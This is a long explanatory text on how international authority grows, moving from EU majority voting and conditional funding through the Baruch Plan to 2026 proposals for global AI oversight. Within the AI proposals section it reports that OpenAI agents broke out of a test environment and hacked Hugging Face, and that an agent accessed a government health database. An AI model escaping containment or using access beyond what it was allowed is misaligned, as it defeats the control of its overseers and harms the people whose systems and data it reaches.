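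Britain had agreed to more than it realised. The Single European Act also allowed majority voting on health and safety at work, and in 1993 ministers used that clause to limit the average working week to 48 hours. Britain could not block the law, so it abstained and then sued, arguing that working hours were social policy, not health and safety. In 1996 the Court of Justice upheld nearly all of the law.

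Later treaties extended majority voting to more subjects, and the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, applied it to asylum, immigration and most criminal justice. Since 2014 a law has needed the support of 55% of member states (now 15 of the 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. Foreign policy, tax, the admission of new members and changes to the treaties still require unanimity. Each extension was a treaty change, so every government consented to it, including some that were later outvoted under it.

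Governments that lose a vote do not always comply. In September 2015 ministers decided to move 120,000 asylum seekers, mainly from Italy and Greece, to other member states, over the opposition of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary took none. The Court dismissed its legal challenge in 2017 and ruled in 2020 that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken EU law, but the scheme had expired by then.

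### Money with conditions

The EU has no police force that could have made Hungary accept asylum seekers, but it can withhold money. This put severe pressure on Greece in 2015. Greece used the euro, had relied on emergency loans since 2010, and owed about 175% of its annual output. In January voters elected Alexis Tsipras, who had promised to end the spending cuts the lenders demanded. Talks failed in June. The European Central Bank (ECB), which issues the euro, stopped raising its limit on emergency lending to Greek banks, and the Greek government closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms.

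Eight days later Tsipras accepted terms that were in many ways harsher. Greece would raise sales taxes, cut pension costs and put state assets worth €50 billion into a privatisation fund. It would also consult its lenders on draft laws in the relevant areas before showing them to its own parliament. In return it could borrow up to €86 billion. The German finance minister had suggested that Greece might otherwise leave the euro for five years.

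Whether Greece consented is debatable. Its parliament approved the terms by 229 votes to 64, and voters re-elected Tsipras in September. Greece was free to refuse, and the lending governments had to answer to their own taxpayers. But refusal would probably have meant a new currency and a banking collapse, and a referendum had not changed the outcome. When Greece adopted the euro in 2001, few Greeks could have known that this would give other governments a say over their pensions.

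The EU's dispute with Hungary was over Hungary's courts and public contracts. In 2018 the European Parliament began a procedure that can end in a country losing its voting rights, but only if every other member agrees that the country has seriously and persistently broken EU values. Poland, whose government was in a similar dispute with the EU, would have refused. So in 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that lets ministers suspend funds by qualified majority when breaches of the rule of law put EU money at risk. Hungary and Poland lacked the votes to stop it, so they threatened to veto the EU's seven-year budget. This won them a delay in the regulation's use while the Court considered their objections, which it rejected in 2022.

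In December 2022 ministers suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funds over corruption and public procurement. Viktor Orbán's government reformed parts of the judiciary, and the Commission unlocked a separate €10.2 billion in December 2023, just before a summit at which EU leaders needed Orbán's cooperation over Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release. Most of the other money stayed frozen until Péter Magyar beat Orbán in the election of April 2026. Magyar had campaigned on a promise to free it, as Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria* reports. His government strengthened the anti-corruption authority, tightened the rules on public contracts and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office.

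On 13 October 2026 ministers lifted the 2022 measures. Hungary could recover only €4.2 billion by then, because it had lost the rest or moved it elsewhere, according to Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026). About €2.2 billion more remains blocked over academic freedom, and the procedure on voting rights is still open. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for up to €10 billion in recovery money. The missing item is a report evaluating tax rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*. The penalty will probably be minimal, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

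The frozen money did not make Orbán give way on most points in more than three years. It did give his opponent something concrete to offer voters, though Hungarians had many other complaints, so it is hard to say how many votes it won. The method may not last. Italy's government wants no rule-of-law conditions in the next EU budget, for 2028 to 2034, according to Il Foglio's *Funds released to Hungary* (2026), and every member government must approve that budget.

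### Revenue and spending in the United States

The EU's regular budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income, and most of it comes from payments by national governments. The United States began with even less. Under the Articles of Confederation, which all thirteen states had ratified by 1781, Congress could declare war and borrow but could not tax. It asked each state for its share of the costs, much as the UN does now, and had no way to make a state pay. The tax scholar Calvin Johnson found that Congress asked for $3.8 million in 1786 and received $663. Congress twice sought the power to levy a 5% import duty, but amending the Articles required the consent of all thirteen states. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and New York blocked the second attempt.

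The Articles of Confederation still required unanimity when the Philadelphia convention met in 1787, but the convention's draft constitution would take effect once nine states ratified it. Rhode Island had not sent delegates, and its voters rejected the draft by more than ten to one. By 1790 it was the only state outside the union. The US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it, and eleven days later a Rhode Island convention ratified the constitution by 34 votes to 32.

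Congress could now tax people and goods without going through the states. Federal customs officers collected duties from importers, and these duties supplied most federal revenue until the Civil War. Congress taxed incomes during that war and again in 1894, but the Supreme Court struck down the second tax in 1895. The Sixteenth Amendment, which three-quarters of the states had ratified by 1913, allowed a federal income tax. State legislatures thus gave the centre what became its largest source of money, at a time when the tax started at 1% and few people earned enough to owe it.

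The US federal income tax grew greatly during the two world wars. Its top rate reached 77% in 1918. Between 1939 and 1945 the number of people paying it rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million, and employers began deducting it from wages. The federal government spent about 3% of national output in 1929, less than state and local governments did. Since the 1970s it has usually spent around a fifth or more.

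Much of that money goes back to the states with conditions attached. Federal grants to state and local governments now exceed $1 trillion a year. Congress has no clear power to set a drinking age, so in 1984 it told states that they would lose some of their highway money if they let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota sued and lost in 1987, and by 1988 every state had complied. The Supreme Court set a limit in 2012, after Congress had threatened states with the loss of all their funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, if they refused to expand it. That funding was more than a tenth of a typical state's budget, and the judges ruled that a threat of this size left no real choice. By that standard, it would be hard to call what Greece accepted in 2015 voluntary.

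The EU moved slightly closer to the American model in 2020, when it agreed to borrow €750 billion, at 2018 prices, to help its members recover from the pandemic. Hungary's recovery money comes from this fund. Unlike Congress in the 1790s, though, the EU cannot levy an income tax on its own to repay the debt.

### Spillover

The American political scientist Ernst Haas argued in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the coal and steel community, that one such step tends to lead to another. Once governments share control of coal and steel, for example, they find that national transport rates still favour their own producers, so they have a reason to regulate transport together too. Haas and his followers used the term "spillover" for this process, in which solving one problem together creates another that governments can only solve by sharing more power.

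Haas also expected trade unions, business associations and parties to start lobbying the new centre, because it now made decisions that affected them, and to come to see it as useful. He had watched this happen among West Germany's Social Democrats, who opposed the coal and steel community at first and later worked within it. Officials at the centre could speed up the process by proposing package deals, and it could work without anybody wanting a European state.

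The euro is probably the best example of spillover. Under the Single European Act, members agreed to let capital move freely. They also wanted to keep their exchange rates steady, and a country that does both cannot set its own interest rates for long, since investors will move money to wherever it earns more. One solution was a common currency, which eleven countries adopted in 1999. The debt crisis after 2009 then showed that banks in one euro country could damage the finances of another's government, and in 2014 the ECB began supervising the largest banks.

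Haas's critics start from De Gaulle's boycott. Stanley Hoffmann, in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), argued that governments would cooperate on tariffs and farm prices but keep control of foreign policy and defence. The French parliament had already voted down a common European army in 1954. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* observes that the EU could not stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

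Andrew Moravcsik put the objection differently in *The Choice for Europe* (1998). He examined the main treaty bargains and argued that national governments made the decisions, mostly to serve their exporters and farmers, and gave power to common bodies to make sure other governments kept their promises. On this account, spillover is a by-product of governments getting what they want.

Haas abandoned the theory in *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975), before the single market revived interest in it. He and many others had underestimated national politics. For decades most Europeans paid little attention to what their governments agreed in Brussels. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in 2009 that this ended once identity and immigration became linked to European integration, and that voters now limit what their leaders can agree to. Outside Europe,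 spillover has a poor record. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda shared railways, an airline and a common market in the East African Community, which collapsed in 1977 amid quarrels over who gained from it.

Spillover seems real, but it affects governments that have already agreed to share a market and a court. It puts pressure on them to share more power, but they can respond by taking power back.

### Measuring the shift of power

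Case studies may make the theory look stronger than it is, because scholars like to study unions that worked. Hooghe, Marks and several colleagues tried to correct for this in *Measuring International Authority* (2017), which scores 76 international organisations for the years 1950 to 2010. They separate two ways for states to give up control. In delegation, states let an independent body such as a secretariat or court set the agenda, draft decisions or settle disputes. In pooling, states still decide, but by majority and with binding results. For each, they code an organisation's written rules on matters such as budgets, membership and policy, then combine the codes into a score between 0 and 1.

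On average, delegation has risen considerably since 1950, and pooling has risen much less. Governments have been fairly willing to let officials prepare decisions (delegation) but reluctant to let other governments outvote them (pooling). The EU scores far above the typical organisation on both. One weakness of the method is that it measures rules rather than conduct, so an organisation whose members ignore its court could still score highly.

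Hooghe, Marks and Tobias Lenz argue in *A Theory of International Organization* (2019) that states with a shared sense of community will sign open-ended agreements whose subject matter can grow, as the EEC's did, while other states prefer a precise contract for a particular job. Most organisations with members from all over the world are set up for a particular job. The UN is an exception, but it has little authority over most of what it discusses. The same research group has found that regional governments inside democracies have mostly gained power since 1950, so national governments have been losing power to them as well.

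The trend is clearer in federations. In *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, Paolo Dardanelli, John Kincaid and colleagues (2019) traced Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States from their founding to 2010. They scored who made the law and who administered it in 22 policy areas at ten-year intervals, and looked at money separately. Every federation except Canada had become more centralised. The centre gained most in making law and less in administration, so states, cantons and provinces often carry out policies they no longer design. Much of this centralisation happened through ordinary legislation, without constitutional amendment.

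Canada's founders in 1867 wanted a strong centre, partly because they had watched the American Civil War. French-speaking Quebec resisted any transfer of power that would put its language and schools under an English-speaking majority, and other provinces benefited from its resistance. Judges in London, who heard Canada's final appeals until 1949, also tended to favour the provinces. A world federation would be more like Canada than Australia in this respect, because most of its members would have a language or religion to protect from the majority.

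The sample contains only federations that survived. Including Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union would have given a different picture.

### How governments have resisted and left

National courts have challenged the centre. From 2015 the ECB bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds to push up inflation, and a group of Germans complained that this went beyond monetary policy into economic policy, which member states had kept for themselves. The Court of Justice approved the programme in 2018. On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court, by seven votes to one, called that judgment incomprehensible and refused to follow it. It gave the ECB three months to show that it had weighed the programme's side effects, for instance on savers and house prices. If the ECB failed to do so, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

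The crisis passed quickly. The ECB released documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission began a case against Germany in 2021 and dropped it that December, after the government promised to respect the primacy of EU law. But the German judges still claimed the right to decide whether the EU had exceeded its powers, and others could make the same claim with worse motives.

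In 2021, during a dispute over political control of Polish judges, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared parts of the EU treaties, as the EU's Court of Justice had interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2025 that national courts cannot set the limits of EU powers on their own and must refer any doubts to it (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). The judges added that the Polish tribunal was not an independent court, because of how politicians had appointed its president and three of its members. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025) reports that a former Polish prime minister called the ruling a "usurpation".

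If 27 national courts could each decide how far European law goes, there would be 27 versions of it. But if the European Court of Justice alone decides the limits of the union's powers, it has little reason to rule that the union has exceeded them. More than sixty years after the Costa case, European law prevails in daily practice, though the highest courts still disagree about who has the final say.

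Britain had a simpler way out under Article 50 of the Lisbon Treaty, which lets any member leave after giving notice. In June 2016, 52% of British voters chose to go, and Britain left in January 2020. Opponents of membership had complained for years about majority voting, the Court of Justice and free movement, so in a sense the success of centralisation led to the exit. The "permanent limitation" of 1964 ended for Britain when its membership did. Leaving was still slow and expensive. The government's independent forecaster expects British productivity to be about 4% lower in the long run than if Britain had stayed, and Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods so that the border with Ireland can stay open. No other member has left since, and several parties elsewhere in Europe have stopped campaigning to leave.

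The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to prevent another world war, failed for nearly the opposite reason, as it never had much power for members to resent. Its main decisions needed unanimity, and any member could leave on two years' notice. The United States never joined because the Senate would not approve the treaty. Members promised to cut off trade with an aggressor, but each decided for itself whether the promise applied. When the League's assembly condemned Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1933, Japan walked out, and Germany left later that year. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, about fifty states imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France did not want to push Mussolini towards Hitler. Italy won the war, and members lifted the sanctions in 1936.

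The Soviet Union broke up despite having far greater central power. Its constitution gave each republic the right to secede, but this had no effect while the Communist Party controlled every republic's government with the army's backing. When Mikhail Gorbachev allowed contested elections, the new republican leaders began to use their constitutional rights. In June 1990 Russia's parliament declared that its laws prevailed over Soviet ones, the opposite of the ruling in Costa v ENEL. Republics then held back tax revenue. Soviet troops killed fourteen people in Vilnius in January 1991, but Gorbachev would not use enough force to hold the country together, and after a failed coup that August he no longer could. In a December referendum 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and the union dissolved before the end of the year. Because it had not formed by consent, it is weak evidence of how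 voluntary unions end. But its collapse shows that courts, taxes and central ministries stop working when regional officials decide to obey somebody else.

### Which of these conditions exist worldwide

Shared markets exist at world scale, and companies have the same interest in fair treatment abroad that Van Gend en Loos had, but they lack its legal remedy. European judges generally refuse to let firms rely on World Trade Organization rules, and when the US Congress approved membership in 1994, it barred private lawsuits based on them. A firm with a complaint has to persuade its government to bring the case, and the government will weigh that against its other interests. Direct effect could fill this gap, but every country's judges would have to apply it against their own government.

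That makes the common court the hardest condition to meet. Fewer than half of the UN's members accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and national courts cannot send it questions. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg could rely on independent judges in six democracies, whose governments mostly obeyed them. Other regions have copied its design with mixed results. Southern Africa's tribunal ruled in 2008 for farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and the region's leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010. They later wrote a replacement treaty that took away individuals' right to sue.

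Attaching conditions to money already works worldwide, but only on countries that need the money. The International Monetary Fund, which was one of Greece's lenders, lends to governments in crisis on terms much like those Greece accepted. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, enough to block the Fund's most important decisions, which need 85%. No global body could put pressure on the United States or China by withholding funds.

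An outside threat helped create both unions in this section. The American states bordered British and Spanish territory. Western Europe faced the Soviet army to its east and relied on American troops for the defence that the Europeans would not organise together. William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that a military threat, or the prospect of expansion, was present whenever states formed a lasting federation. The world has no outside enemy, so a shared danger, such as nuclear war, would have to take its place. Deudney counts the lack of an outside enemy as an advantage, because governments often use foreign enemies to justify repression.

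The right to leave is the one condition that plainly holds today, since states can withdraw from nearly every international body. It makes joining safer, and the British case suggests that a union can survive a member's departure. The right would be much harder to keep under a world government, which would have no reliable control over force if nuclear powers could leave, but which few states would agree to join if none could. Leaving would also isolate a country more than it isolated Britain, which could still trade with the United States, China and other countries outside the union. A country that left a union of all the others, or refused to enter it, would have no outside countries to trade with, and could face the kind of pressure Rhode Island faced in 1790, when the US Senate voted to cut off its trade.

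## Fear of a dangerous technology as a reason to create a world authority

Governments might also accept a common authority because they fear a technology more than they fear each other. Suppose a weapon could cause a catastrophe everywhere, whoever built it. If a treaty only has states promise not to build it, each state still has a reason to build it first, because a rival might be doing so in secret. An authority that could inspect every country and punish violators would remove that reason. The United States made this argument internationally in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs.

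### The Baruch Plan

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to work out how to rid the world of atomic weapons. Its members were the states on the Security Council and Canada. The State Department asked a group of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, to prepare the American position. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied many of the ideas. Their report became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report (1946), after Lilienthal and the diplomat Dean Acheson.

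The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. A country needs the same uranium, and much of the same equipment, whether it wants electricity or bombs. If every government ran its own atomic industry, inspectors would have to notice small amounts of missing material in plants whose managers might be helping to hide it. The advisers therefore wanted an international agency to own the dangerous parts of the industry: the uranium mines, the plants that enrich uranium and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries could do the rest under licence. This would make cheating easier to detect, because any enrichment plant outside the agency would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. The agency would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs and some time to react.

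President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead", and proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would have the power to:

- own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with the raw materials
- license and inspect all other atomic activity, with a right of entry for its inspectors
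- do its own research, to keep it at the forefront of atomic knowledge
- promote peaceful uses

Baruch also added punishment, which the advisers had left out. He wanted fixed penalties for states that possessed a bomb, made material for one, seized the Authority's plants, obstructed its work or ran dangerous projects without a licence. The Security Council would deal with offenders, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect one, though the veto would stay for everything else. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew, in stages.

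Baruch insisted on the clause on the veto, though Acheson and Lilienthal thought it was a mistake. A state that seized an atomic plant would be close to war with the others, which could respond without the Council's permission, so the clause added little safety and gave Moscow a reason to refuse.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, each government would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 1 August Truman signed a law that stopped Americans from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including the British, who had helped to build the bomb. On 30 December the commission approved the core of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet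 Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them, and the talks broke down in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether any version of the plan could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. The plan asked him to open Soviet territory to foreign inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. The Authority, most of whose members would probably have been friendly to Washington, would have decided where the Soviet Union could build reactors. The United States would not give up its lead until it could be sure that nobody else would get a bomb.

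If the plan had worked, the Authority would have come close to being a world government in a single field. It would have made binding rules, owned an industry and reported offenders to a Council that could punish any state, but it would not have had an army. States instead created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Its inspectors check that governments are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, a method that Lilienthal's advisers had rejected. The agency owns none of the plants it inspects, and it reports serious violations to the Security Council, where the veto applies. Nine states now have nuclear weapons.

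### The Security Council as lawmaker

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, refuse them shelter and tighten border controls. This time governments accepted the duties. The Council had until then mostly used its powers under Chapter VII of the Charter against particular countries or in particular conflicts, whereas the new duties applied everywhere and had no end date.

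Many of the UN Security Council's requirements came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, but the Council made much of this one binding on every state in a single meeting. The Council also set up a committee to collect reports from governments, and every UN member sent at least one.

The Council did something similar in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, after it was revealed that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a secret network. The resolution required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups, and to secure the materials and control their export. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, objected that fifteen states should not legislate for the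 whole world. It voted in favour after the sponsors gave assurances that the resolution did not authorise force.

Both resolutions succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed partly because they required less of powerful states. They targeted private groups that almost every government already wanted to stop, and did not restrict the permanent members' own weapons. Governments wrote and enforced the laws themselves. Pressure to comply came mainly from outside the UN, especially from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that publicly lists countries with weak controls on illicit money. Foreign banks become wary of listed countries.

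The Security Council did not define terrorism in Resolution 1373, which left each government free to decide who counted as a terrorist. Human Rights Watch found in 2012 that more than 140 governments had passed or revised counter-terrorism laws since the September 11 attacks, and that many of the laws were broad enough to use against peaceful critics.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) generalises the fear behind the Baruch Plan. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. His argument can be set out in steps:

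1. People will go on inventing things, and nobody can tell in advance what every invention will make possible.
2. There may be a black ball in the urn. Nuclear weapons need rare material and large factories, but this is a fact of physics that nobody chose. Bostrom imagined a world of "easy nukes", in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current.
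3. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes in secret, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.
4. In that condition, a black ball would make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom set the bar for this at the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.
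5. So if invention continues and the urn contains a black ball, civilisation can probably survive only by leaving the semi-anarchic condition.

Besides easily made nuclear weapons, Bostrom imagined weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, and a climate so sensitive that ordinary people's fuel use would ruin it. A technology could also be dangerous without anyone knowing. Before the first atomic test, physicists had to calculate whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere.

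He considered four ways to prevent such a catastrophe. People could stop developing dangerous technology, but this works only if every country does it, and somebody has to make sure they all do. They could try to change people's motives, but if a million people were willing to use an easy nuke, persuading 99% of them would still leave 10,000. The other two are preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to stop any state. Easy nukes would require both, since a single country with poor policing would endanger all the others.

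Bostrom illustrated such policing with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear round the neck. Computers would analyse the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He recognised that a government could abuse such a system, and presented his argument as one consideration to weigh against others. He argued that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis was false, without claiming that it was true.

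One reply is that the urn is a poor model of invention. A technology's danger depends on the defences that exist when it arrives, and people invent defences too, such as vaccines and early-warning systems. This makes black balls less likely but does not rule them out. For example, nobody has found a dependable defence against a large nuclear attack in eighty years.

Critics also argue that a world government would itself be dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in 2018, after a draft of the paper appeared, that a world government could make one disastrous choice for everyone, whereas separate states can avoid each other's mistakes. Others, including the economist Bryan Caplan, fear a tyranny that nobody could end. A government that alone controlled a black ball might also use it. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to want an effective world authority, but it does not show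 that people could build one and keep it safe.

The argument is also much weaker for technologies that need scarce materials or big factories. States have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without watching everyone, because enrichment plants are hard to hide. For AI, the strength of the argument therefore depends largely on whether building a dangerous system will continue to require enormous data centres.

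### What governments and campaigners propose for AI

UN Secretary-General Guterres and three founders of OpenAI, including its chief executive Sam Altman, have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most powerful AI models, according to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*. Government support grew after incidents in 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

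President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal on 21 September. The official text, the Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists leaders or ministers from twenty states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. By late November 32 states had joined, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

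The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA. Enikos' *AI* reports that Stubb prefers a body within the UN, but told Politico that the question should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of its link to the UN.

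This is a long way from a government. The signatories have not said which capabilities would trigger a meeting, or what the states would do at one. The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks even this is the wrong demand. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that a world agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already hold AI companies liable under existing laws, including those against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

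At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to agree "within the next year" on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports. The framework would cover safety tests, common standards and reports of serious incidents across borders. Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy for technology, has said that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and would help countries build their own safety institutions. The hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal, and there was no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall in his successor's term.

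In a video message to the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A large enough group of countries could put this pressure on companies without a world authority, much as banks put pressure on countries that the Financial Action Task Force lists.

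The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has published a far more demanding plan. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit AI development until it is safe to continue.

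The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Developers could do somewhat smaller runs under supervision. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a registered facility, where inspectors could monitor their use. The coalition would also track the production of new chips and prohibit research that makes superintelligence easier to build. Members could act against a dangerous project even in a country that had not signed, and as a last resort could disable or destroy its facilities. A state could withdraw, but that would not protect it from such action.

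The table compares these proposals with the four powers of a government.

| Proposal | Binding law | Revenue | Force | Final say in disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes, on atomic energy | Not settled, but would own mines and plants | Members' forces | Security Council, with no veto on punishment |
| Resolutions 1373 and 1540 | Yes, on all states | UN dues | None of its own | Security Council, with the veto |
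| Finland and Norway's call | None yet | None proposed | None | Stays with states |
| Guterres's framework | No | Voluntary contributions to a fund | None | Stays with states |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, on members | Paid for by members | Members' forces | Stays largely with members |

None of the AI proposals would create an authority with an independent source of revenue or an army. MIRI's draft comes closest to the Baruch Plan in the activities it would control, but it relies on inspection, whereas Baruch wanted ownership.

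### American refusal and Thiel's warning

The US government opposes even the milder proposals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He gave his reasons the following February in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), saying that rules for AI must be local to fit the needs of particular peoples, and that bureaucracy and central control would hold back AI's benefits. The administration also fears that Russia and China would shape any global standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

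The 2026 incidents did not change this position. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would not stifle AI, and compared people who worry about it to those who warn about climate change, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. The next day the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, where Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States does cooperate when this gives nobody authority over it. After the New Delhi summit it joined China and dozens of other countries in a non-binding statement on trustworthy AI, as The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports. In September it agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents.

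In 1946 the United States, which had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The positions are now almost reversed. Most of the governments asking for international control of AI have no leading AI company of their own, while the United States, which has the most, has refused. China is more open to a global body, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The United States may have feared losing its advantage in both cases, but in 1946 it was willing to give up its monopoly under certain conditions, and it has offered nothing comparable for AI.

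Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, has a more basic objection, that a world state would be totalitarian and would stop technological progress. In a 2023 talk at the Oxford Union, he attacked Bostrom's paper for recommending extreme policing and world governance. He developed the point in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat and in lectures on the Antichrist later that year. Thiel recalled *One World or None*, a short film that atomic scientists backed in 1946, and argued that fear of extinction always leads people to the same solution, a single world state. In his religious version of the argument, the Antichrist takes power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety.

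Thiel's political argument does not depend on his theology. Its best evidence is that fear has led campaigners to call for world government, as it led Einstein and the atomic scientists to do after Hiroshima. Frightened governments also pass bad laws, as some did after Resolution 1373. But fear of nuclear war, the strongest case so far, produced an inspection agency, some treaties and large national arsenals, not a world state. Thiel's position also offers little protection if the danger from AI is real, since he wants above all to avoid slowing down. Douthat asked him whether the surveillance and AI companies he backs might be building the tools that an Antichrist would use.

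### Whether a narrow mandate stays narrow

Supporters of a treaty reply that they are asking for a ban on one activity. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that each country could prohibit superintelligence at home, and that all of them could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. He called this well within the existing tools of statecraft and compared it to nuclear arms control. In October 2025 prominent scientists and public figures signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support for superintelligence and scientific consensus that it is safe. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for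 ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

The history of arms control supports them. The IAEA has existed for almost seventy years without acquiring an army or the power to tax. The body that enforces the 1997 ban on chemical weapons finished overseeing the destruction of all its members' declared stockpiles in 2023, and it has not tried to govern anything else. The spillover that Haas saw in Europe depended on a shared market and a strong court, which neither body has.

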